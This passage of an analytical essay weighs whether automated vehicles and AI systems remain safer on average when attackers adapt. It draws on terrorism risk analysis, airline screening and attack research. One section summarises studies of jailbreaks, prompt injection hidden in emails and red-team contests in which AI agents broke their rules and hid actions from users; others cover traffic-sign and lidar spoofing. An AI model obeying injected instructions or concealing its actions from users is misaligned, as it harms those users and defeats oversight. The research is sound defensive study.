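| B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both targets | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Protecting only B is the best choice in the top row, so the conventional analysis is sometimes correct. Brown and Cox add that it remains correct if the attacker does some research but cannot learn enough to change targets. For instance, if research moved the estimate for B to 40% or 80%, and the estimate for A to 25% or 35%, B would be the better target whatever the attacker found.

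Better information can also deter attackers. In the bottom row, there is a 28% chance that the attacker learns neither attack would work and gives up. Brown and Cox conclude that defenders may sometimes gain by revealing credible evidence of their precautions, an option with no equivalent when protecting against storms or mechanical faults.

### The defence of probabilistic methods

Brown and Cox were replying to Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues (2010), who had defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) had criticised the department's work on biological attacks for faults ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way it modelled terrorists' behaviour. Ezell and colleagues maintained that expected losses are still a useful first indicator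 of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, whether the judgement is about a terrorist, an earthquake or a machine.

This is partly right. Brown and Cox's figure of 576,000 is itself an expected value. An analyst who knew that the attacker could investigate B would put probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 into a conventional event tree and get the right answer. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information with decision trees or game trees. They object to skipping that work and asking experts to guess the probability of each attack.

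In a letter to the journal, Ezell and Collins replied that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know. They also complained that toy examples do not show the proposed alternatives would work on problems of realistic size, and that Brown and Cox had dismissed the intelligence community's judgement without proof.

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that analysts cannot account for knowledge that attackers have but the analysts lack. They added that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experts' forecasts of political events and conflicts were slightly less accurate than random guesses.

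Ezell had pointed to a US military forecasting programme that required 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox responded with an evaluation of that programme, which found that very simple models could almost reach the target by predicting that each period would be the same as the last. Those models missed the start and end of every conflict.

Brown and Cox's examples refute the claim that attackers pose no special difficulty. They are weaker evidence of how large the errors are in practice. When the attacker can investigate only target B, the conventional recommendation saves about 6% fewer lives than the best one, a modest loss given how uncertain all the inputs would be. The conventional recommendation more than doubles the expected deaths when the attacker can investigate both targets.

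More recent official advice falls between the two positions. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls the use of traditional methods against intelligent, adaptive opponents "a significant challenge", but includes probabilistic risk assessment among nine methods that suit different questions. Probabilistic risk assessment is more reliable for narrow questions, such as whether a border detector will pick up a given level of radiation. By the same reasoning, engineers can measure how often a robotaxi obeys a forged sign much more reliably than anyone can estimate how often people will forge signs.

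### Planning for the attacker's best response

Cox instead prefers two-level optimisation. The defender lists the available defences, works out the attacker's best response to each, and chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

The two targets illustrate the method if the attacker now wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences. If the defender protects only B, the attacker can expect 300,000 deaths at A and 60,000 at B, and strikes A. If the defender protects only A, the attacker strikes B and can expect 600,000 deaths. If the defender splits the budget, the attacker does best by striking B, with 120,000 expected deaths. The defender should therefore split the budget. The defender doesn't have to guess the probability that the attacker will choose A, because the choice follows from the attacker's aims and the defences.

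Two-level optimisation requires the defender to know those aims. Robust optimisation, which Brown and Cox recommend, requires less knowledge. The defender draws up an "uncertainty set" containing every set of attack probabilities consistent with what is known, then chooses the defence with the smallest worst-case loss. The three rows in the table of expected deaths can serve as the uncertainty set. The worst case is 612,000 deaths for protecting only A, 342,000 for protecting only B, and 144,000 for protecting both lightly, so the defender should again split the budget.

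Splitting the budget is the cautious choice, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than protecting only B if the attacker cannot investigate anything. The answer also depends on which attacks the defender includes in the set. Including every imaginable attack would justify almost any expense. If the defender leaves out the attack that eventually happens, the set gives no protection against it.

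Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) proved a more general result in *Nature plays with dice* for a defender dividing a limited budget among many sites. The best policy against chance is to concentrate spending on the sites where it does the most good, whereas a strategic opponent calls for spreading it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. A robotaxi company that wants the lowest ordinary crash rate should likewise work on whatever causes the most harm per mile, even if this leaves untouched some rare and severe weakness that an attacker would look for.

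Game theory deals with strategic opponents directly, but Rios and Rios Insua object in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* that its standard solutions assume each side knows a great deal about the other's aims and beliefs, which is unrealistic when both are trying to hide them. In their method, the defender describes the attacker's possible aims and beliefs with a probability distribution and works out the best attack for each possibility. The probability of each attack is then the share of possibilities in which it is best.

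The attacker has beliefs about what the defender will do, so the defender may have to model the attacker modelling the defender, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop adding levels when they have no more information to put in, then test whether changing their remaining guesses changes the recommendation. Their method produces the attack probabilities that Ezell and colleagues want, but derives them from a model of the attacker's decision, as Brown and Cox insist.

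### How probing can defeat a good profile

A system can perform well on average and still do worse under attack than a much cruder one. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) made this argument about the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which US airports had used since 1999. CAPS compared passengers with a secret profile and selected the most suspicious for a thorough search, along with a few chosen at random.

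Chakrabarti and Strauss consider an airport that can thoroughly search 8% of passengers. They assume that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If the airport chooses people at random, it catches

0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29% of terrorists.

Under CAPS, the airport searches the 6% of passengers who match the profile and another 2% chosen at random. If the profile flagged half of all terrorists, the airport would catch 51% of them, compared with 8% if it chose the same number of passengers entirely at random. The profile beats random selection as long as it flags more than 6% of the terrorists who actually attack.

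But passengers can tell when staff search them thoroughly. A terrorist group can therefore send its members on ordinary flights without weapons, see which of them pass without a search, and use one of those for the attack. If the group were certain that its chosen member did not match the profile, only the random searches would still be a danger, and the airport would catch

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%.

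That is three percentage points worse than choosing everyone at random. The secret profile now wastes most of the airport's thorough searches, because the group knows whom the profile will miss.

A passenger's score may rank differently on each flight, so one trip without a search does not prove that the attacking group can safely use that member. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each number of trial flights and for profiles of different quality. CAPS became worse than random selection when the group required four trial flights without a search, and after six the profile was useless. A more accurate profile made little difference, because it only forced the group to try more members before finding one who could pass.

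Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that probing can also discourage an attack. They imagine a lone terrorist who will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Ordinary screening would catch him 20% of the time and a thorough search 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of selecting him for the thorough search. If he does not probe, his chance of success is 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 80% = 41%, so he attacks. If he takes a trial flight first, there is a 60% chance that he is searched thoroughly, learns that his chance of success is only 15%, and gives up. Otherwise he attacks with an 80% chance of success. Probing therefore lowers the chance of a successful attack from 41% to 0.4 × 80% = 32%.

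The two papers differ mainly in how many tries they assume the attackers get. With the same figures, a group of five members whose scores were independent would have a 92% chance of including at least one who does not match the profile, and that member could attack with an 80% chance of success. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that real groups are so large or so varied, and they think intelligence services may notice connections between members. People are scarce and risky to use as probes. Someone testing software can often make thousands of tries at almost no cost, which is closer to the situation Chakrabarti and Strauss describe. However, a software company can watch for unusual activity and change its system within days, whereas Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that the CAPS profile stayed the same for long periods.

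### When an average does carry over

Average performance is still a good guide to total harm in some conditions, which the inequality for the misleading signs, (1 − *q*)(*h* − *s*) > *q*(*S* − *H*), helps identify.

If attackers can affect only a small share of the system's use, *q* is small and ordinary driving accounts for most of the total. Having few attackers does not guarantee this, because a single person may be able to reach every car in a fleet. In the invented example, *q* had to stay below about two in a million, but it could be much larger for a car that did only slightly worse than people at misleading signs.

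Even a large number of weak attackers may do little damage, because *S* is the harm in the worst situation they can actually bring about. The traffic cones in San Francisco stopped robotaxis but did not make them hit anyone. Engineers can keep *S* low by limiting what a successful attacker can do, for instance by designing a car so that no remote command can make it speed up. Whether *S* is low is easier to check than how many attackers there are, because it depends more on the system than on other people's intentions.

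Deterrence lowers *q* even when a serious weakness exists. Martonosi and Barnett calculate that its effect could be large. In their example, airport security stops 35% of attempts, and the minimum chance of success that terrorist groups require before they try is spread evenly between 25% and 75%. The overall chance of a successful attack is 52%. If security stops 40% of attempts, that chance falls to 42%. The drop is twice the five-point gain in security because some groups no longer try. Martonosi and Barnett stress that these inputs are guesses. Deterrence is likely to be weaker against someone who can test an attack in private and launch it from another country.

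Finally, attackers may gain no more from attacking the machine than from attacking the human it replaces. *S* is then no larger than *H*, and the system keeps its advantage even if attacks are common. An attack like the one in New Orleans, which used a single rented truck, may be such a case. The comparison has to assume the attacker's best method against each target, because the best methods may differ. A forged sign may be the best way to make a robotaxi crash but useless against a human driver, whom an attacker could more easily blind with a laser.

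## What attack experiments have found

Researchers attack AI systems under controlled conditions to find situations where they fail. These experiments can show that a flaw exists, how much effort it takes to find, and how far performance falls when someone exploits it. They help estimate *S*, the rate of harm in a situation the attacker has chosen, but not *q*, the share of use that attackers will affect, because volunteers who break a system for prize money may behave very differently from criminals or soldiers. Most experiments also count forbidden actions or missed objects rather than injuries, so they cannot show how many people an attack would hurt.

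The most informative experiments test the same system twice, once with a fixed list of attacks and once against people or programs that adapt their attacks to the system. Most of this evidence comes from tests on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because a failed attack on one costs little and injures nobody. Experiments on cars are slower and much smaller.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

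In a jailbreak, a user gets a language model to give help that its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, and the model follows them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against these attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found that almost no attacks succeeded. Such evaluations typically reuse a fixed set of known attacks, or run a general search program without adjusting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adjusted their search to each defence. In their main method, a program proposed attacks, scored how well each one worked, and used the scores to improve the next batch.

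| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95% for each |
| Training on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

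Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, compared with 96% for adaptive attacks on MetaSecAlign. If a company used the 2% as its forecast and one attack in ten came from someone who adapts, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 96%, or about 11%, more than five times the forecast.

Keeping the defense MELON secret from attackers helped a little. MELON runs the model a second time with a different, hidden request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same suspicious action again. An attack program given no information about this check still succeeded 76% of the time, and one given full details succeeded 95% of the time.

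Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tasks, the participants collectively broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. People may therefore still break a defence that survives an automated attack. However, because the results compare one program with a crowd, they do not show that a typical person would beat the program.

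Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they gave their attackers plenty of computing power. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed. They think filters are worth having against casual attackers, even though adding more filters did not stop adaptive ones.

A contest in September 2025 suggests that layered defences can stop many attackers, but not all. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed the results of 217 active players who had ten days to attempt 11 tasks. About 98% solved the introductory task, which had simple protection, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several stages of defence.

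### Competitions to hijack AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending emails, editing files or buying goods. The security company Gray Swan AI has run large public competitions in which people try to make agents break their rules in simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) analyses one held in March and April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later one with newer models.

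| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | about 3.2% |

The two competitions used different rules and models, so the last row does not show that agents failed to improve between them. In the later competition, an attack usually counted only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer to the user. For example, an agent might mark an urgent email as read and then leave it out of its summary to the user.

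In the 2025 competition, participants successfully attacked every model in every scenario. They succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall, 27.1% when they hid instructions in outside material, and 5.7% when they addressed the agent directly. Zou and colleagues replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attack per scenario made the models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario brought most models close to 100%. This roughly matches the search formula, by which ten independent tries with a 20% chance each succeed at least once 89% of the time.

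Differences between models were much larger in the later competition. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 600 tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.5, and about 34 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For both models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants do not seem to have been running out of ideas.

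Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but participants made only about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be almost 1% per attempt after 320 failures in a row.

### One attack, many systems

Both competitions provide evidence about correlated failure, because researchers could try an attack designed for one model on the others. Dziemian and colleagues collected 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of these attacks worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Buying agents from several suppliers may therefore protect a company against mediocre attackers, but much less against those who can break the strongest model.

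A single person can find an attack that works on many models and in many scenarios. One participant in the later competition submitted 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Zou and colleagues had already warned that shared weaknesses create a risk of correlated failures across different AI systems.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. These failures would matter to an attacker who needs a particular agent to fail at a particular moment, but not to one who sends the same email to thousands of agents.

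The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, whereas a real attacker might build up to the harmful request over several. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and caution against reading them as the frequency of attacks in the real world.

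Despite these limits, a competition shows more about adaptive attackers than a fixed test can. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which worked on the later study, argues this in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, and also that security tests have to keep changing.

### Better performance without better security

The competitions give little evidence that systems become harder to attack as they get better at their ordinary work, which would have helped the aggregate net-safety argument. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success with scores on a test of difficult science questions and found only a weak correlation (−0.31 across the 13 models), which could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often.

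The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from the 2025 competition. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that differences in capability account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mainly to how much effort its developer put into them. If the same is true of robotaxis, a falling crash rate is weak evidence that a fleet is getting harder to attack, and the company has to work on resisting attacks separately.

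### What it costs to find a flaw

AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different forbidden requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first system, because a publicly known method worked. The second required a new method and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

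AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Progress was also uneven. AISI researcher Davies (2025) reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models that anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than models kept on their developers' servers. Developers cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, and users can switch off the models' separate filters.

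In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measured the financial cost of jailbreaking AI models. Its researchers built a program that combined known jailbreaking techniques in many ways, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry or hacking.

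| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every area, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found, probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, probably more than $14,000 |

This negative result for two models is consistent with AISI's finding that every system it tested could be broken. FAR.AI tested newer models and simulated a low-effort attacker, while AISI used experts who could invent new attacks. FAR.AI notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and that the $14,000 figure applies only to its own tools. It also held some attacks back from the test.

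Making an attack harder can lower *q* by deterring attackers, but the effect depends on who they are. Requiring seven hours of expert work would deter most pranksters but hardly any intelligence agencies. The effect also depends on whether attackers can choose another target. Someone who wants advice on making a poison can use the least-defended model on the market, so the best-defended models do little to stop that person. Someone who wants to paralyse a city's robotaxis has to attack the fleet that operates there, so that fleet's security matters much more.

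### Traffic signs and commercial cars

In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) considered whether driverless cars can still be safer than human drivers when attacked. They ran no experiment, but they noted that researchers often give themselves access that outsiders would lack, such as the internal parameters of the car's image-recognition software. They tentatively concluded that driverless cars could remain safer within a defined area if companies protect the software and its training data.

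An attacker without that access can develop an attack on publicly available software and hope it also works on a real car. This has worked at least occasionally. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system, and presents this as the first such success.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands and reproduced three published methods of using printed stickers to hide a sign from a car's camera. They used two kinds of practice software and the stop or speed-limit signs that each car could read, which gave 30 combinations, and tested each one three times.

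Only two of the 30 combinations worked, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and those two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original researchers' tests on unfamiliar software. One method that had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car failed on all four of these cars.

These failures are good evidence that published success rates exaggerate the danger to a typical commercial car. They are weaker evidence about any single combination, because three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. An average over four different models is also the wrong figure for a fleet of identical cars, because an attack that averages 6.7% could work on every car if the fleet consisted of the one vulnerable model.

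Wang and colleagues think one reason for the attacks' failures is that cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack works on each with a probability of 90%, the sign stays hidden only 0.9^10, or 35%, of the time.

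The same memory makes a false sign more dangerous, because the sign has to fool the car only once. If it has an independent 50% chance of doing so in each of ten detection attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. An attack that hides a real sign has to work in all ten, so with the same 50% chance it would succeed about once in a thousand tries. A feature that defeats one attack can therefore strengthen another, and an adaptive attacker would switch to the one that works better.

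But memory cannot explain all the results. The car that the stickers fooled had memory, and the only car without it resisted every attack. The test conditions may also have favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the cameras had far more time to recognise each sign than they would at normal speed. The test measured whether the car displayed the right sign to its driver, not whether a driverless car would have stopped.

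### Interference with lidar

Many driverless cars also use lidar, a sensor that measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A stronger laser at the roadside can drown out the reflections, which hides real objects from the car, or imitate them, which makes the car detect objects that do not exist. People cannot see these lasers, so a human driver can still see a pedestrian who vanishes from the lidar data. In this situation, *S* could be much larger than *H*.

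Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested lidar spoofing at realistic speeds. They drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards a pedestrian at 60 km/h, while a roadside device tracked the car from up to 110 metres away. At least 96% of the time, the car's software did not detect the pedestrian until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the distance it needs to stop once the brakes are on.

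This part of the experiment tested only the sensor and its detection software. The pedestrian stood beside the lane, and the software was not driving the car. In a separate test, Sato and colleagues used a small self-driving vehicle with a popular open-source driving program and a single lidar. Normally it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable dummy car. Under attack it failed to detect the dummy and drove into it, but at only 5 km/h. In another run, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. The study did not show a self-driving car crashing at road speed, although Sato and colleagues think it very likely that their device could cause this.

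Newer lidars have features that partly protect them. Some vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it almost impossible to insert false objects by the usual method. Others give their pulses a signature so they can recognise their own reflections. This signature limited an earlier attack to removing about 20% of the measured points, but Sato and colleagues designed a new attack that removed 96% or more in stationary tests.

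The new attack was less convincing on the road. At 60 km/h, it always hid the pedestrian from the detection software at distances beyond 40 metres, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. The software missed the pedestrian about half the time at that closer range even without an attack, so the attack made no clear difference when the car most needed to brake.

Other researchers have interfered with lidar in different ways. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), lasers disrupted a vehicle's ability to work out its position from a map. In tests with real vehicles, three popular positioning methods each made errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors can create phantom obstacles and hide real ones. The mirrors caused dangerous behaviour in the same open-source family of driving software, although the researchers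 tested many arrangements only in simulation.

A robotaxi usually has several kinds of sensor, so an attack on one will not necessarily cause a crash. *SoK* (2025) reviews sensor attacks from the first false signal to the car's final movement. It finds that a laser attack that hides an object can succeed only if the car relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and if the interference continues almost without a break while the car is close to the object. If a camera or radar detects the object and the car gives that detection enough weight, the attack fails. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have countermeasures of their own, and they warned several manufacturers before publishing.

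These attacks also need equipment at a particular place and affect the vehicles that pass it. They are more like a forged road sign than like the 2015 remote takeover of a Jeep, which went through the car's communications and could in principle have reached many vehicles at once.

Nearby cars may be able to expose an attack. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), simulated vehicles compared their lidar data with their neighbours'. If one car detected an obstacle that the others did not, or missed one that they detected, the system checked for interference. It correctly identified every type of attack in the simulation. But the method relies on attackers being able to deceive only one car at a time, so an adaptive attacker would try to deceive several.

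## How large an attack must be to cancel the safety gain

To kill as many people as automated vehicles would save across a country, attackers would have to reach a large part of the fleet, kill many people in each attack, or attack very often.

### The break-even frequency

Suppose that *N* automated vehicles save *g* lives per vehicle each year by crashing less often than human drivers. An attack compromises a share *f* of them and kills *k* people per compromised vehicle, or *f* × *N* × *k* people in all. If such attacks happen *r* times a year, their expected deaths equal the lives saved when

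*r* × *f* × *N* × *k* = *g* × *N*, which gives *r* = *g* / (*f* × *k*).

This *r* is the break-even attack frequency. Attacks at half that frequency would use up half the safety gain.

The United States has about 39,000 road deaths a year and about 290 million vehicles. Suppose automated vehicles replaced all of them and cut deaths by 80%, close to the reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports. They would save 31,200 lives a year, so *g* is about 0.000108. The table shows how often an attack would have to happen to cancel that gain.

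| Share of vehicles compromised (*f*) | *k* = 0.001 | *k* = 0.01 | *k* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 times a year | about once a year | once in 5 years |
| 10% | about once a year | once in 9 years | once in 46 years |
| 100% | once in 9 years | once in 93 years | once in 465 years |

These figures strongly support the argument that the fleet is safer on average. An attack that compromised 1% of vehicles and killed one person for every hundred compromised would cause about 29,000 deaths, and attackers would have to repeat it about once a year to cancel the safety gain. An attack that compromised 10% of vehicles and killed one person for every 20 compromised would kill 1.45 million people, as many as die on US roads in 37 years. It would cancel the gain if it happened only about twice a century, but a critic who rejects the fleet because of expected deaths alone has to believe that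 a disaster of that size would happen that often.

The defender cannot disprove this from the operating record, which rules out only takeovers more frequent than about one every two years, because six of the nine frequencies in the table are lower than that. The case is also weaker if the cars are only slightly safer than people. For cars that cut deaths by 10%, like those in RAND's early-introduction scenario, every break-even frequency is eight times lower, and the attack that kills 1.45 million would cancel the gain if it happened about once every 370 years.

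Attacks would vary in size, so an analyst has to add up *r* × *f* × *k* for each size and compare the total with *g*. If an attack that killed 300 people happened every month, one that killed 3,000 every year, and one that killed 30,000 every ten years, they would kill an average of 9,600 people a year, a little under a third of the lives saved.

The number of vehicles, *N*, cancels out of the formula. A fleet of 4,000 cars with the same *g* would save 0.43 lives a year, an attack on 10% of it with *k* at 0.05 would kill 20 people, and the break-even frequency would still be about 2% a year. A small fleet therefore limits how many people an attack can kill, but it does not improve the balance between gain and risk unless attackers ignore it because it is small. Robotaxis do have an advantage here, because Waymo's cars each drive more than three times as far in a year as the average American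 vehicle, so each can save more lives.

### How many people a compromised car would kill

The most explicit public estimate of *k* comes from Consumer Watchdog's *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report in which an American campaign group and anonymous car-industry engineers considered ordinary cars with internet connections. They imagined attackers who infect cars over weeks or months with software that disables the brakes and airbags at the same moment in the evening rush hour. About 7% of US vehicles are on the road then. Consumer Watchdog assumed that the infection reaches 80% of the vulnerable cars, that 80% of the infected cars on the road crash, and that one crash in 200 kills someone. The result is

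0.07 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 200, or about one death per 4,500 vulnerable cars.

Consumer Watchdog then raised this estimate to as much as one death per 1,000 cars, because attackers might steer cars into worse crashes and emergency services might not cope. If the flaw affected 3 million cars, roughly one year's US sales by a large manufacturer, about 3,000 people would die. Attacks of that size would have to happen about ten times a year to cancel a gain of 31,200 lives. The estimate is rough, but Consumer Watchdog was campaigning against connected cars, so it had no reason to choose a low number.

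With only 7% of cars moving, a *k* of 0.05 would require each moving car to kill 0.7 people on average. One vehicle can kill many people if someone aims it at a crowd, as in New Orleans, but most cars in a mass attack would not be near a crowd. But someone who controlled driverless cars might be able to start parked ones, and robotaxis spend much more of the day on the road than private cars. Both factors would raise *k* above Consumer Watchdog's figure, although an operator that noticed the attack quickly might stop some of the cars.

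More formal risk models also depend on guesses. *Quantitative Cybersecurity Risk Management for Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Bailey, 2018), a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, models 24 possible accidents and attacks on a fleet of ten vehicles, including an intruder taking over a remote operator's computer. Bailey gave each event a frequency and a distribution of financial losses, then simulated total yearly losses thousands of times. Eleven of the attacks end in a deliberate crash, and their assumed frequencies add up to about one such crash every two years before any security measures. Bailey had to assume most of the inputs because public data was lacking, and the model leaves out events that affect a whole fleet.

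### Disabled cars in Manhattan

Attackers could also do harm by stopping cars. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) simulated what would happen if hackers immobilised many connected cars at once. On a three-lane road, traffic stopped completely in about 85% of runs, because the disabled cars happened to form a barrier across every lane.

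The chance of a barrier depends on simple geometry. Each car takes up about 7 metres of lane in dense traffic, so nobody can weave between two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes if their centres are less than 14 metres apart. On a two-lane road 1 kilometre long, a random pair is that close with a probability *p* of about 2.8%. If each lane contains *n* disabled cars, there are *n*² pairs, and the chance of a blocked road is

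1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*²).

With six disabled cars in each lane, there are 36 pairs and a 64% chance of a barrier, although the disabled cars make up less than 5% of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The formula closely matched the simulations and the recorded positions of real drivers.

Vivek and colleagues then applied it to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into pieces that drivers could not travel between, and far fewer places had access to a hospital or fire station. That is about 30% of the cars in medium traffic. The four largest manufacturers each made around 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Disabling every car from one of them at rush hour had more than a 40% chance of breaking up the street network, and disabling every car from two had more than a 95% chance.

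No comparable event has happened, so nobody can check these predictions against experience. The model also leaves out deaths. Some people would surely die if ambulances could not reach them, but an analyst would have to estimate how many to put this attack into the break-even formula. Waymo's fleet is too small and too spread out to break up Manhattan in this way, but smaller attacks can still do local damage. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars across Manhattan blocked over 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

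A newer paper, *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026), simulates sending false information to a single connected vehicle or to a group travelling together. It examines how a false message disturbs nearby traffic but does not cover the compromise of a whole fleet.

### What lets one attack reach many cars

In 2017 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called a "fleet-wide hack" the biggest concern for autonomous vehicles, according to RAND's *Ensuring Cybersecurity Is Vital for a Driverless Future* (2018). How far a single compromise can spread depends mainly on what the vehicles share.

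The first thing the cars share is software. Consumer Watchdog observed that no carmaker had as much as 20% of the US market, and that an attack written for one make would probably fail on another. This suggests an upper limit of 20% for *f*, but *f* can exceed that limit when carmakers share suppliers. Several competing carmakers use the operating system Linux, for example. The flaw behind the 2015 Jeep takeover was in an entertainment system made by the supplier Harman, and the recall covered about 1.4 million vehicles, or roughly 0.5% of the US total. If a few companies supplied the driving software for most automated cars, *f* could be far above 20%.

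Carmakers also update their vehicles' software over the air. An intruder who controls the update server and can make a malicious update look genuine may be able to reach every car that accepts it. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a security assessment by EU member states, lists misuse of updates among its 14 top risks, out of 107. It also considers suppliers that act under pressure from a government, which would not need to break in because they already have access.

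Updates can fail without an attacker, as in 2023, when a faulty one disrupted vehicles made by the American company Rivian (Risk & Insurance, *Cyberattacks On Outside Suppliers Threaten Automakers With Millions In Liability*, 2026). Updates also let a company repair a dangerous flaw in every car within days, so giving them up would leave other weaknesses open for longer. A company can instead send each update to a few cars first and watch for problems. This limits how many cars receive an update that causes trouble immediately, but it doesn't limit the spread of one designed to stay dormant until a set date.

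Remote assistance links cars that may otherwise work independently, as the San Francisco power cut showed. An intruder in the assistance centre could do more than delay the cars, depending on what remote staff can do. If staff can only suggest a route, and the car still refuses to hit anything, *k* should stay low. If staff can steer and accelerate, the intruder can too. Bailey notes that companies want fewer operators than vehicles to save money, which means each operator's computer gives access to several vehicles.

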